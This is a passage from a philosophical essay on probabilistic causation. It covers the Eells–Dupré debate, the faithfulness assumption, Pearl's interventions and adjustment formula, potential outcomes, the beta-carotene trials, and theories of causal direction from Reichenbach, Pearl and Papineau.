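Eells defended the stricter requirement in *Probabilistic Causality: Reply to John Dupré* (1987). According to Dupré, Eells replied that causal claims are always relative to a population. Smoking is a positive cause of cancer among people without the gene, a negative cause among carriers, and a mixed cause in the population as a whole. This description is more precise than an average. Eells also complained that averages depend on accidental facts about the population, and he called an average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". If smoking harmed the hearts of people who don't exercise and protected the hearts of people who do, then on Dupré's definition, whether smoking caused heart attacks would depend on how many people exercised.

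"If so", Dupré answered, "perhaps it is God who owes us an apology." He sees nothing odd in the effects of smoking depending on how much people exercise, since they also depend on accidents of human biochemistry. He has several objections of his own:

- On Eells's view, we cannot say which population a causal claim is true of until we have found all the relevant factors.
- A controlled experiment measures only an average effect, so on Eells's view it reveals almost nothing about whether one thing causes another.
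- Thirty-one relevant factors are enough to produce over two billion contexts, a number comparable to the human population. Many contexts would then contain nobody.
- It is arbitrary to care so much about factors that reverse an effect while ignoring factors that merely strengthen or weaken it.

The objection about experiments is the most serious, because experiments are the best evidence for causal claims. But Dupré's definition also has a gap, because it would not count treatment as a cause of recovery in the psychoanalysis example, where the average effect is exactly zero even though treatment makes a difference to both rich and poor patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the two men agree on which factors are causally relevant and disagree only about which kind of relevance should be called "cause". Hitchcock likewise thinks that both concepts are legitimate,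 with Eells looking for something like a law of nature and Dupré for a fact about the present population. Eells himself seems to have found some use for averages, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Probabilistic Causation*, he offered the difference between Dupré's two sums as a measure in 1991.

### The contraceptive pill

Hesslow described in 1976 how a cause can also have opposite effects on the same person. As Hitchcock presents the example, contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots), but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a considerable risk factor for thrombosis. The pill therefore lowers the overall probability of thrombosis among young, fertile, sexually active women who do not smoke.

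In an invented example, the pill always prevents pregnancy, and 5 of every 10,000 women who take it develop thrombosis. Among women who do not take it, the figure is 12 for those who become pregnant and 2 for those who do not. If 80 per cent of women without the pill become pregnant, their overall risk is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2, or 10 in 10,000. The pill lowers this to 5 in 10,000, so ΔP is −0.0005. But among women who do not become pregnant, the pill raises the risk from 2 to 5 in 10,000.

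Background contexts do not help here. The pill influences pregnancy, so pregnancy does not belong in the contexts, and without it the only comparison left is 5 against 10. On Cartwright's definition, the pill therefore prevents thrombosis. Detecting the harmful route requires holding pregnancy fixed, which her rule forbids.

Hitchcock distinguishes the pill's net effect from its component effects along each route, by analogy with net and component forces in physics. Which of them matters depends on the question. A woman who avoids the pill for fear of thrombosis, and uses no other contraception, is mistaken, because the net effect matters to her. But a drug company that refused to develop a safer pill, on the grounds that its pill already prevents thrombosis, would be guilty of sophistry, because it could remove the harmful component.

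The same distinction applies to Berkeley. An applicant's sex influences their choice of department, which in turn influences their chance of rejection. Choice of department is therefore an effect of C, and by Cartwright's own rule it does not belong in the contexts, although she includes it. In the overall comparison, being a woman did make rejection more likely, mainly through the choice of department. The figures for individual departments concern a different route, from an applicant's sex to an admissions committee's decision. That route is the relevant one for judging whether departments discriminated, but not for explaining why the university had so few women.

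### Faithfulness

If only 30 per cent of women without the pill became pregnant, their risk of thrombosis would be 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2, or 5 in 10,000, the same as with the pill. The two routes would cancel exactly, and ΔP would be zero. Methods for inferring causes from data usually assume that such cancellation does not happen. They represent causes by a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The faithfulness assumption is that variables are independent, overall or with other variables held fixed, only when the arrangement of the arrows guarantees it. There is an arrow from the pill to thrombosis, so it would violate faithfulness if the two were independent only because the numbers happened to balance. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums up the assumption as "no causation without correlation".

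The usual defence is that exact cancellation is too unlikely to worry about. The pregnancy rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and only one value makes ΔP zero. If the rate varies continuously, the probability that it has exactly that value is zero. Papineau similarly calls a real cause with no correlation "something of a freak". Wood and Spekkens used the same reasoning to object to fine-tuned explanations of entanglement.

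But near-cancellation is not as unlikely as exact cancellation, and the two look the same in a limited sample. With a pregnancy rate of 31 per cent, the pill would lower the risk of thrombosis by 1 in 100,000. A study would need about 40 million women in each group for a difference of that size to be twice its standard error. Kennaway notes the possible reply that this is a reason to collect more data, not to give up the assumption.

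Kennaway's own objection is that some systems routinely cancel influences because that is their function. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature by turning up the heating when the weather gets colder. If it works well, the temperature hardly changes however high the heating is, so the two are uncorrelated even though the heating warms the room. Cruise control and the regulation of body temperature in mammals work the same way.

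In his simplest simulation, the temperature P is the sum of the heating O and the weather D, all measured from a target of zero. The controller changes the heating at a rate proportional to the error, so that dO/dt = −kP for some constant k. Kennaway let the weather vary at random for a million time steps and found these correlations:

| Pair | Direct influence? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and temperature | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
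| Weather and temperature | Yes | 0.043 |
| Weather and heating | No, only through temperature | −0.999 |

Correlations below about 0.05 are indistinguishable from zero in these simulations, so the only strong correlation is between the two variables with no direct link. For comparison, if each variable counts as "high" when it is above average, and assuming normal distributions, ΔP is about 0.001 for high heating and high temperature, and about −0.97 for warm weather and high heating.

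The argument that cancellation needs a lucky choice of numbers does not apply here. Since P equals −(1/k) × dO/dt, the correlation between heating and temperature depends on the average of O × dO/dt. Over a period of length T, that average is

[O(T)² − O(0)²] / 2T.

The heating has upper and lower limits, so the numerator of this fraction stays bounded while the denominator grows with time. The average therefore approaches zero for every value of k, so neither adjusting the thermostat nor collecting more data will produce a correlation.

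A defender of faithfulness can point out that the standard methods were designed for graphs without loops, and a thermostat creates a loop because the heating affects the temperature and the temperature affects the heating. Kennaway agrees that such systems fall outside the standard methods, but objects that they are common in biology, psychology and the social sciences, where an investigator may not know that a control system is present.

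Background contexts would reveal the heating's influence in principle. The weather affects the temperature and the heating does not affect the weather, so the weather belongs in the contexts. With the weather held exactly fixed, more heating always goes with a higher temperature. But this is hard to use in practice. When a tenth of the variation in the weather goes unrecorded, Kennaway's figures imply that holding the rest fixed leaves a correlation of only about 0.13 between heating and temperature. A good thermostat also responds to the same weather in nearly the same way each time, so there are hardly any cases with the same weather and different heating to compare. To find out what the heating does, someone would have to disconnect the thermostat and set the heating by hand.

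## Observing a cause and bringing it about

While a thermostat is connected, the weather largely determines the heating, and the heating is uncorrelated with the indoor temperature. If someone sets the heating by hand instead, the weather no longer determines it, and the heating and the indoor temperature rise and fall together. Setting C from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, is an intervention, which Judea Pearl writes as do(C). P(E|do(C)) is the probability E would have if someone brought C about, while P(E|C) is the probability of E among the cases where C occurs in the ordinary way.

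Pearl and Mackenzie, in *The Book of Why*, accept that causes raise the probability of their effects, but they object to writing this as P(E|C) > P(E). "Raise" is a causal word, since it implies that C does something to the probability of E. The inequality means only that someone who learns that C has occurred should think E more likely, which can also be true when E causes C or when something else causes both. Philosophers spent decades trying to exclude such cases by holding background factors fixed. Pearl and Mackenzie argue that there was no general way to choose these factors without causal notions, because the factors to hold fixed are confounders, and "confounder" is itself a causal notion. They would instead write P(E|do(C)) > P(E), where do(C) means that C is brought about by intervention.

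Their example of a firing squad shows the difference even where there are no exceptions. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, and two soldiers, who are perfect shots and fire only on command, shoot the prisoner. A reporter who keeps records for many days will find that on each day either all five events occur (the order, the signal, the two shots and the death) or none does. Each event is constantly conjoined with every other, and ΔP is 1 for every pair. But suppose the first soldier decides to fire without a signal. The prisoner dies, while the second soldier presumably does not fire. Seeing the first soldier shoot is conclusive evidence that the second one did, but *making* the first soldier shoot has no effect on the second. The reporter could not work this out from more records of the same kind.

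### What an intervention changes

Pearl uses causal graphs without loops to work out what an intervention does. The variables with arrows into C are its parents. In the barometer example, air pressure is the only parent of both the barometer and the storm:

barometer ← pressure → storm

The Markov condition connects the graph with probabilities. Once the values of a variable's parents are fixed, the variable is independent of all the others except those it influences, directly or through a chain of arrows. Pressure therefore screens off the barometer from the storm.

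As before, let B be low pressure, C a fall in the barometer and E a storm. By the definition of conditional probability, P(B & C & E) always equals P(B) × P(C|B) × P(E|B & C). The Markov condition allows us to drop C from the last factor:

P(B & C & E) = P(B) × P(C|B) × P(E|B).

Each variable now has one factor, its probability given its parents. For a low-pressure day with a fall and a storm, the product is 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.133, which matches the 133 such days in the earlier table of 1,000.

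Now suppose that someone pushes the barometer's needle down every day. Pressure no longer affects the barometer, so we delete the arrow between them. In the formula, we replace P(C|B) with 1, because the barometer now falls whatever the pressure, and leave the other factors alone:

P(B & E|do(C)) = P(B) × P(E|B).

| | Days without interference | Days with the needle pushed down | Share with a storm |
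|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, barometer falls | 190 | 200 | 0.70 |
| Low pressure, barometer does not fall | 10 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Other days, barometer falls | 40 | 800 | 0.10 |
| Other days, barometer does not fall | 760 | 0 | 0.10 |

If someone pushes the needle down, there are 140 storms on the low-pressure days and 80 on the others, for a total of 220. Holding the needle up gives the same total, so P(E|do(C)) and P(E|do(not-C)) are both 0.22. The observed probabilities were 0.596 after a fall and 0.108 otherwise, because a fall is evidence of low pressure only when no one has produced it.

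This calculation assumes that the intervention changes only how C comes about. It would fail if, for example, the person pushing the needle also seeded clouds. It also assumes the Markov condition, which does not hold for every set of variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways of defending the condition. Pearl relies on a theorem he proved with Thomas Verma, which shows that the condition holds if each variable's parents and unrecorded factors together completely determine its value, and the unrecorded factors for different variables are independent. Pearl thinks that large-scale systems are deterministic, so he attributes probabilities to hidden causes, much as Hume did. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines instead treat the condition as an empirical claim that seems to hold for a great many systems.

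### The adjustment formula

Smoking differs from the barometer because it does affect the outcome. Let C be smoking, E lung cancer and B living in the country, with arrows from B to C, from B to E and from C to E. The joint probability is

P(B & C & E) = P(B) × P(C|B) × P(E|C & B).

Making everyone smoke deletes the arrow from B to C, and with it the factor P(C|B):

P(B & E|do(C)) = P(B) × P(E|C & B).

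To get the probability of E, add up this expression over the possible values of B:

P(E|do(C)) = Σ P(E|C & B) × P(B).

This is the adjustment formula. The ordinary conditional probability is the same sum, weighted by where smokers live instead of where everyone lives:

P(E|C) = Σ P(E|C & B) × P(B|C).

The adjustment formula gives the average that Dupré proposed as a definition of causation. The earlier figures are therefore the risks if everyone smoked (8.0 per cent) and if nobody did (4.5 per cent).

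The formula works if B satisfies three conditions, where B can be several factors together:

- B contains no effects of C.
- B blocks every path between C and E that starts with an arrow into C.
- Both C and not-C sometimes occur at every value of B, since otherwise P(E|C & B) or P(E|not-C & B) is undefined.

A path here is any series of connected arrows, whichever way they point. Holding fixed a common cause or an intermediate step on a path blocks that path. A collider, which is a variable that two arrows on the path point into, blocks the path by default, but holding fixed the collider or one of its effects can unblock the path.

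Because of colliders, holding more factors fixed can make an estimate worse. Pearl and Mackenzie discuss a study of smoking and adult asthma. In their simplest version, parents' smoking influences whether their child takes up smoking, and both parental smoking and an unobserved predisposition can cause childhood asthma. The predisposition also causes asthma in adults. The path is

smoking ← parental smoking → childhood asthma ← predisposition → adult asthma.

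Childhood asthma is a collider, so this path does not distort a simple comparison of smokers with non-smokers. But suppose researchers look only at people who had asthma as children. Those whose parents did not smoke are more likely to have the predisposition, since something must have caused their asthma, and they are also less likely to smoke. Smoking could therefore seem to protect against adult asthma. The researchers could not have detected this problem from time order, because childhood asthma usually comes before smoking.

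Sometimes researchers can calculate the effect of an intervention even when they have not measured a confounder. Suppose that a gene influences smoking and lung cancer, as Fisher suggested, and that smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs. If the gene does not affect tar directly, a plain comparison of smokers with non-smokers gives the effect of smoking on tar. The effect of tar on cancer follows from the adjustment formula with smoking held fixed, which blocks the path through the gene. Combining the two gives the effect of smoking on cancer:

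P(E|do(C)) = Σ P(T|C) × P(E|do(T)),

where the sum covers the possible amounts of tar, T. Nobody has to observe the gene, or even know whether it exists. However, the result depends on the assumption that smoking has no other route to cancer, which Fisher could have disputed.

Weinberger thinks causal graphs explain why philosophers no longer argue much about whether a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every context. In his view, Eells and others insisted on this requirement partly because they lacked a general method for eliminating confounding. With such a method, an average across contexts is a good measure of an effect. Suppose exercise lowers the risk of heart disease by 0.2 for the quarter of people with a family history and by 0.1 for everyone else. The average reduction is 0.125, and researchers can estimate it without knowing anyone's family history, as long as nothing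 confounds the comparison.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians often use another notation, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman's work on agricultural experiments in 1923 and which Donald Rubin extended to observational studies in the 1970s. Each person has two potential outcomes. E₁ means that the person would get E if exposed to C, and E₀ that they would get E if not exposed. Nobody can observe both for the same person. We see E₁ for people who were exposed and E₀ for people who were not, so

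ΔP = P(E₁|C) − P(E₀|not-C).

Subtracting and adding P(E₀|C), the risk that the exposed people would have had without exposure, splits this into two parts:

ΔP = [P(E₁|C) − P(E₀|C)] + [P(E₀|C) − P(E₀|not-C)].

The first bracket is the average effect of C on the people exposed to it. The second is the difference the two groups would have shown if nobody had been exposed. For the barometer, the first bracket is zero and the second is the entire 0.49. For smoking in town and country, if place is the only confounder, the brackets are 0.032 and −0.042, as calculated in the last section.

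The same notation reveals a problem with Pearl and Mackenzie's inequality. P(E|do(C)) and P(E) agree about the people who are exposed anyway, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the unexposed:

P(E|do(C)) − P(E) = P(not-C) × [P(E₁|not-C) − P(E₀|not-C)].

The inequality P(E|do(C)) > P(E) tests whether C would raise the probability of E among people who do not already have C. If a drug cures the patients who now take it but would harm everyone else, P(recovery|do(drug)) is lower than P(recovery). The average effect in the whole population is the difference between P(E|do(C)) and P(E|do(not-C)). With ordinary conditional probabilities, either comparison gives the same verdict, because P(E|C) is greater than P(E) exactly when it is greater than P(E|not-C).

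At least one of the two potential outcomes never happens, so potential outcomes are counterfactual, like the clause Hume added to his definition. Reviewing *The Book of Why* for Boston Review, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that nobody can think about interventions without counterfactuals. Someone who decides not to drop a glass lamp because it would break must accept that it would have broken if they had dropped it. In *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019), on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, Pearl replied that one can calculate averages over a population without counterfactuals, by erasing arrows, and check them with experiments. He agrees that counterfactuals are necessary for some questions, such as whether a drug caused a particular patient's death.

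### Randomised trials

If a coin toss decides who is exposed, exposure is independent of what would happen to each person without exposure. P(E₀|C) then equals P(E₀|not-C), so the second bracket is zero and ΔP equals the average effect on the exposed. The coin toss also makes the exposed people representative of everyone in the trial, so ΔP is the average effect on all of them. In the graph, the coin replaces all the usual parents of C. As Maudlin points out, the assignment still has causes, but they plausibly influence nothing else of interest.

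These equations describe probabilities. In an actual trial, chance leaves some difference between the groups, which tends to shrink as the trial grows. People may also change their behaviour when they know which group they are in, so researchers use placebos where they can.

A trial also relies on a causal assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inferring from a trial that a drug works uses a special case of the Markov condition. Randomising removes every parent of the treatment, so treatment and recovery should be independent if the treatment has no influence on recovery. Without that assumption, a correlation between them would not be evidence of an effect.

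### Vitamin A and beta-carotene

In the Norwegian study that Suppes used to illustrate prima facie causes, men with a low vitamin A intake were more likely to develop lung cancer. The study did not show whether a high intake helps prevent the disease.

Researchers later ran large trials of beta-carotene, a pigment in carrots and leafy vegetables that the body converts into vitamin A. The Alpha-Tocopherol, Beta-Carotene Cancer Prevention Study, or ATBC, enrolled 29,133 male smokers in Finland, aged 50 to 69, and randomly assigned them to take 20 milligrams of beta-carotene a day, vitamin E, both or a placebo for five to eight years. The researchers reported in 1994 that 474 of the 14,560 men who received beta-carotene had developed lung cancer, compared with 402 of the 14,573 who did not. ΔP is about +0.005, roughly two and a half times its standard error. The men who received beta-carotene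 had an 18 per cent higher rate of lung cancer and an 8 per cent higher overall death rate.

The Beta-Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, or CARET, gave 18,314 Americans either a placebo or a daily combination of 30 milligrams of beta-carotene and a large dose of vitamin A. The participants were smokers, former smokers and workers exposed to asbestos. The researchers stopped the trial in January 1996, 21 months early. After an average of four years, people taking the supplements had a 28 per cent higher rate of lung cancer and a 17 per cent higher death rate.

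In 2022, Elizabeth O'Connor and colleagues pooled four trials with 94,830 participants for the US Preventive Services Task Force. The odds of lung cancer were 20 per cent higher with beta-carotene (95 per cent confidence interval, 1 to 42 per cent). Two of the trials, of American doctors and of women working in health care, included few smokers and found no clear effect. The evidence of harm therefore comes mainly from people who were already at high risk.

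A supplement given to smokers is a different variable from vitamin A in the diet. The capsules contained far more beta-carotene than most people eat and none of the other substances in vegetables, and most of the people in ATBC and CARET had smoked for decades. The trials therefore leave open whether a different diet would have helped the men in Norway, but they do refute the inference from the Norwegian data that giving smokers more of the nutrient would protect them.

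The contrast also appears within a single group. The ATBC researchers found that men who had more beta-carotene in their blood at the start of the study were less likely to get lung cancer later. Perhaps these men smoked less, or something else in their food protected them. Beta-carotene might also be harmless at ordinary levels but harmful to smokers at high doses. The trials do not show which explanation is right, and Suppes's caution about advising heavy smokers to eat carrots still seems reasonable.

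### Circularity

The definition of an intervention contains causal notions. Weinberger describes an ideal intervention on C as one that sets C's value so that C no longer depends on its usual direct causes, and that influences C's effects only through C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes theories like Pearl's as "non-reductionist" for this reason. *Non-Reductive Conceptual Analysis* also counts Cartwright's theory and the philosopher James Woodward's as non-reductive. Woodward proposed in 2003 that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability.

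Pearl does not try to reduce causation to anything else. Pearl and Mackenzie compare this approach to geometry, where "point" and "line" are undefined but mathematicians still prove theorems about them. They think any definition of causation in terms of observed probabilities must fail, because those probabilities do not determine what would happen under an intervention.

Woodward replies that the circle is not vicious. To find out whether beta-carotene causes lung cancer, researchers must know that the random assignment affected who took the capsules and that it did not affect cancer in some other way. Both are causal claims, but neither is the claim that beta-carotene causes cancer, so the researchers can learn something new. This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't help someone who shares Hume's aim of explaining what "cause" means without using the idea of causation, because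 every causal claim still rests on others.

### Causes that nobody can change

Some causes are difficult or impossible to change, such as a person's sex or the gravity of the Moon. Some statisticians have concluded that these are not causes at all, under the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman made a related objection about obesity. People can lose weight through diet or exercise, which may affect how long they live differently even if they reach the same weight. Hernán and Taubman therefore think that "the effect of obesity on mortality" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the intervention.

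Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, answers that do(obesity) stands for the smallest change that would make a person obese and alter nothing else except what obesity itself affects, not for any particular way of changing weight. Doctors discuss the effects of blood pressure in the same way, although every method of lowering it has side effects. The effect of the condition itself is also useful to know. If smoking had no effect on cancer, no cigarette tax could reduce cancer by reducing smoking. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, adds that claims about such ideal interventions can be tested, because they carry information about the effects of things people can manipulate.

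Pearl's answer works best when the variable is a single, well-described condition. He concedes that body mass index is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which he would ideally describe by many factors. "Vitamin A intake" is similarly coarse, since it covers both carrots and capsules, and the same change in intake may have opposite effects on lung cancer depending on the source. Hernán and Taubman's demand to specify the intervention is good advice in such cases, even if Pearl is right that effects do not depend on anyone's ability to intervene.

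Woodward's definition of an intervention also doesn't depend on what people can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intervention is a suitable kind of causal process from outside the system, and it need not involve people. For Woodward, it need not even be physically possible, as long as there is a definite answer to what would happen if it occurred. For example, Newton's theory implies how the tides would change if the Moon were in a different orbit, so the Moon's position counts as a cause of the tides.

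The same reasoning applies to stones that people drop on Earth. P(falling|no gravity) was undefined because there were no cases to count, but P(falling|do(no gravity)) is zero according to any adequate theory of gravity. Hume would regard the theory's laws as regularities among actual events, so a follower of Hume can accept this value only if those regularities also determine what would happen in cases that never occur.

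## Telling cause from effect

C raises the probability of E exactly when E raises the probability of C, so probability differences alone don't show which is the cause. Interventions can show this. Inoculating people changes how many of them catch cholera, but curing a patient of cholera does not change whether they were inoculated.

To prove this, recall that P(C & E) − P(C) × P(E) = P(C) × P(not-C) × ΔP. Swapping C and E leaves the left-hand side unchanged, so it must leave the value of the right-hand side unchanged too:

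P(C) × P(not-C) × [P(E|C) − P(E|not-C)] = P(E) × P(not-E) × [P(C|E) − P(C|not-E)].

If C and E both have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, the two differences in square brackets have the same sign.

In Haffkine's cholera figures, 276 of the 749 people who escaped the disease had been inoculated (37 per cent), compared with 3 of the 69 who fell ill (4 per cent). Escaping cholera therefore raises the probability of having been inoculated, so the probability-difference criterion wrongly makes escape a cause of inoculation. Choosing the direction with the larger difference would also give the wrong answer, since the difference is 0.33 from escape to inoculation and only 0.11 from inoculation to escape. The two differ because about a third of the people were inoculated while 92 per cent escaped.

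Constant conjunction doesn't separate cause from effect unless its definition mentions time, although it looks more promising because a storm can follow every fall in the barometer even if some storms come without a fall. If every fall is followed by a storm, then every day without a storm is also a day without a fall. Without a reference to time, the absence of a storm is as good a candidate for the cause of the barometer staying up as a fall is for the cause of a storm.

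### Putting time into the definition

Hume, Good and Suppes distinguished causes from effects by requiring causes to come first. Haffkine inoculated people before they escaped cholera, so of the two, only the inoculation can be the cause. Investigators routinely reason this way, but they need to know when each event happened. Fisher suggested that early cancer makes people want to smoke. The fact that patients smoked for years before their diagnosis does not refute this, because the disease may have begun long before a doctor found it.

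Requiring by definition that causes precede their effects creates two problems. It makes backward causation a contradiction in terms, although some physicists and philosophers have proposed backward causes to explain the correlations between entangled particles. Their proposal may well be false, but it seems to be a hypothesis about the world, not a misuse of the word "cause". The requirement would also make any attempt to explain the direction of time by causation, such as Reichenbach's, circular. Papineau (2022), in *The Statistical Nature of Causation*, objects that the requirement leaves unexplained why causes come first, which he thinks needs explaining because the basic laws of physics do not distinguish between past and future.

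Cartwright thought that her background contexts made time order unnecessary. To test whether inoculation causes escape from cholera, we hold fixed the other causes of escape, and to test the reverse, we hold fixed the causes of inoculation. If those causes determine who gets inoculated, escape makes no difference to the probability of inoculation, and the test correctly finds that escape is not a cause. But if inoculation also depends partly on chance, escape still raises the probability of inoculation in every context, so the test wrongly counts it as a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davis and Eells both argued convincingly that Cartwright's account sometimes counts effects as causes of their own causes.

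### Forks open to the future

Reichenbach's definition of a cause mentions time order, but he also looked for the direction of causation in the probabilities. He called a conjunctive fork open to the future if an earlier event forms the fork with two correlated events and no later event does. A fork is open to the past if only a later event forms it, and closed if an earlier event and a later one both do. Reichenbach proposed that the direction from cause to effect is the direction in which most open forks point. In our world, many forks are open to the future and few or none to the past.

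His theatre troupe illustrates why. On the figures used earlier, each of the two leading actors is ill on 17 per cent of nights, and both are ill on 7.3 per cent. Tainted food screens off one illness from the other. Suppose the theatre cancels the performance whenever either actor is ill. Each actor is then ill on 64 per cent of the cancelled nights. If their illnesses were independent on those nights, both would be ill on 41 per cent of them, but both are ill on only 27 per cent. The cancellation therefore does not screen off one illness from the other and does not close the fork.

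A perfect record of the cause would close the fork. If a laboratory tested the food the next morning and never made a mistake, a positive result would screen off the illnesses from one another exactly as the tainted food does. Reichenbach can allow for some closed forks, since he needs only that the open ones mostly point the same way. But the direction of causation in a closed fork depends on what happens in other forks rather than on its own probabilities.

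### Chains, forks and colliders

Later work on causal graphs found that common effects say more about direction than common causes do. Suppose that X and Z are each connected to Y, with no arrow between X and Z. There are four possible arrangements, and if no influences cancel, they produce only two patterns:

| Graph | X and Z overall | X and Z with Y held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z (chain) | Correlated | Independent |
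| X ← Y ← Z (chain) | Correlated | Independent |
| X ← Y → Z (fork) | Correlated | Independent |
| X → Y ← Z (collider) | Independent | Correlated |

No amount of data on these three variables can distinguish the chains from the fork, because any probabilities that fit one of them fit the others. Take the probability of a day with low pressure (B), a fall in the barometer (C) and a storm (E). Each graph gives it as a different product:

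- barometer ← pressure → storm: P(B) × P(C|B) × P(E|B) = 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.133;
- barometer → pressure → storm: P(C) × P(B|C) × P(E|B) = 0.23 × 0.826 × 0.7 = 0.133;
- barometer ← pressure ← storm: P(E) × P(B|E) × P(C|B) = 0.22 × 0.636 × 0.95 = 0.133.

The products agree because P(B) × P(C|B) and P(C) × P(B|C) are two ways of writing P(B & C), and likewise for B and E. They also agree for every other kind of day. Graphs that imply the same independencies are called Markov equivalent, but they can still imply different results for interventions. If the barometer lowered the pressure, pushing the needle down every day would bring storms on 60 per cent of days. In the fork, storms would still occur on 22 per cent of days.

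A collider produces a distinctive pattern of correlations, which can reveal which way the arrows point. *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau, 2025) gives an example in which anxiety and weight are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with high blood pressure. If high blood pressure caused anxiety, then heavier people, who have higher blood pressure, would also tend to be more anxious. They are not, so high blood pressure does not cause anxiety, and by the same reasoning it does not cause weight. If there are no hidden common causes, anxiety and weight must both cause high blood pressure. If there may be hidden common causes, the conclusion is weaker, because something like social class might influence both anxiety and blood pressure without either affecting the other. High blood pressure still would not cause anxiety or weight.

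Colliders can also show which way the arrows point in a chain or fork once we add more variables. Suppose that pupils at private schools get better examination results, but that the difference disappears among pupils whose parents have the same income. Income might influence both schooling and results, or it might be the middle of a chain. Suppose also that distance to the nearest private school is correlated with choice of school but not with income. Choice of school is then a collider between distance and income, so the arrow runs from income to school. If hay fever is correlated with results but not with income, the other arrow runs from income to results, which leaves only the fork.

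Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that some possible set of further correlations would always settle the direction of causation in this way, but not that the world contains the variables needed.

### Pearl's uniqueness theorem

With time order, we do not need to search for colliders. Pearl proved in 1988 that the probabilities determine a single causal graph if

1. the variables have dates, and only earlier ones can cause later ones;
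2. every combination of their values has a probability above zero;
3. there are no hidden common causes; and
4. the probabilities satisfy the Markov condition and the minimality condition.

The minimality condition requires that no arrow can be deleted without violating the Markov condition. It is weaker than faithfulness, so it allows the influences of the contraceptive pill on thrombosis to cancel overall. The arrow from the pill to thrombosis remains because the pill still makes a difference to thrombosis when pregnancy is held fixed.

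One can find the graph by taking the variables in order of time and drawing arrows to each one from the smallest set of earlier variables that screens it off from the other earlier ones. In the barometer example, the order is pressure, barometer, storm. The barometer is correlated with pressure, so it gets an arrow from pressure. The storm gets an arrow from pressure alone, because pressure screens it off from the barometer and the barometer does not screen it off from pressure.

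Without the second condition, this smallest set may not be unique. If the barometer fell on all low-pressure days and no others, pressure and barometer would each screen off the other from the storm, and the arrow into the storm could come from either. Brown's early bus and his appointment raise the same difficulty. Constant conjunctions also violate the condition, since if a storm follows every fall, a fall without a storm has probability zero. The theorem therefore does not apply to the perfect regularities that Hume took causation to consist in.

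The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that the theorem in many ways carries out the project that Reichenbach and Suppes began. But the theorem takes time order for granted, does not define "cause", and requires that there be no hidden common causes, which is itself a causal condition. Papineau suggests a way to avoid this last problem. Mistakes due to a hidden common cause become apparent when we add that cause to the variables, so a reductionist can identify the true causal order with whatever order remains after every possible addition. This removes the causal condition, though nobody could check every addition.

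Papineau also adapts a definition from Daniel Hausman that mentions neither time nor hidden causes. On this definition, A causes B exactly when

- A is correlated with B;
- everything correlated with A is correlated with B; and
- something correlated with B is not correlated with A.

The barometer does not cause storms on this definition, because a sticky needle is correlated with the barometer's readings but not with the weather. The definition assumes that every effect has some source of variation independent of its other causes. Papineau defended theories of this general kind in 1992 and 2001, but he now rejects them because influences can cancel. If the pill's two effects on thrombosis cancelled exactly, the pill would fail the first condition and not count as a cause. A definition of causation has to hold even in such unlikely cases.

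### Papineau's directed regularities

Papineau's present theory looks for causal direction in the laws that produce correlations, instead of in the correlations themselves. The regularity used earlier to derive ΔP shows how this works:

E ↔ (C & A) or D.

As before, let C, A and D be independent, with A present in 30 per cent of people and D in 10 per cent, and let half of the population have C. An investigator sees only C and E. The hidden factors are distributed as follows:

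| Hidden factor | Among people with C | Among people without C | Among people with E | Among people without E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 70% | 18% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 43% | 0% |

The regularity alone has no direction, since it only rules out certain combinations of the four factors. But the hidden factors are independent of C and correlated with E. For Papineau, this asymmetry makes C the cause and E the effect.

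He states the theory for systems of laws. Each law determines one quantity from some of the others and a noise term, which stands for everything else that makes a difference. It must be possible to order the quantities so that each depends only on earlier ones. X causes Y exactly when Y depends on X, directly or through intermediate steps, in such a system whose noise terms are independent of one another.

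For anxiety, weight and blood pressure, the laws might be

weight = e₁

anxiety = e₂

blood pressure = a × weight + b × anxiety + e₃.

Algebra allows us to rewrite them so that weight and anxiety seem to depend on blood pressure:

weight = (blood pressure)/a − (b × e₂ + e₃)/a

anxiety = (blood pressure)/b − (a × e₁ + e₃)/b.

The new equations are as true as the old ones. But if e₁, e₂ and e₃ are independent, the new noise terms are dependent because both contain e₃, so only the original order gives the direction of causation.

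In *The Causal Structure of Reality*, Papineau (2021) presents this theory as a return to the regularity theories that Lewis had urged philosophers to abandon in 1973. Papineau (2026) develops it at book length in *Causation*. On this theory, laws without exceptions connect causes with their effects, as Hume required, and probabilistic independence determines which is the cause and which the effect. A positive ΔP is then evidence of causation rather than causation itself. On this theory, that evidence is usually good because exceptionless laws with independent noise terms guarantee the Markov condition.

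Papineau's test also deals with the Manchester hooters. Anyone who claims that the hooters help cause the London workers to leave at five must add another factor to explain why the workers also leave at five when the hooters are broken. That factor, "five o'clock with broken hooters", never occurs together with "five o'clock with working hooters", which is one of the causes of the hooters sounding. The two factors are therefore not independent, so the system fails the test.

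The theory is neutral about what laws are, so a follower of Hume can combine it with the best-system account. The probabilities are harder for a Humean to accept. In a finite population, two unrelated factors almost never occur together in exactly the proportion that independence requires, so Papineau cannot define independence by actual frequencies. He takes correlations to be "underlying lawlike tendencies" that samples reveal only imperfectly.

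### Systems that run the wrong way

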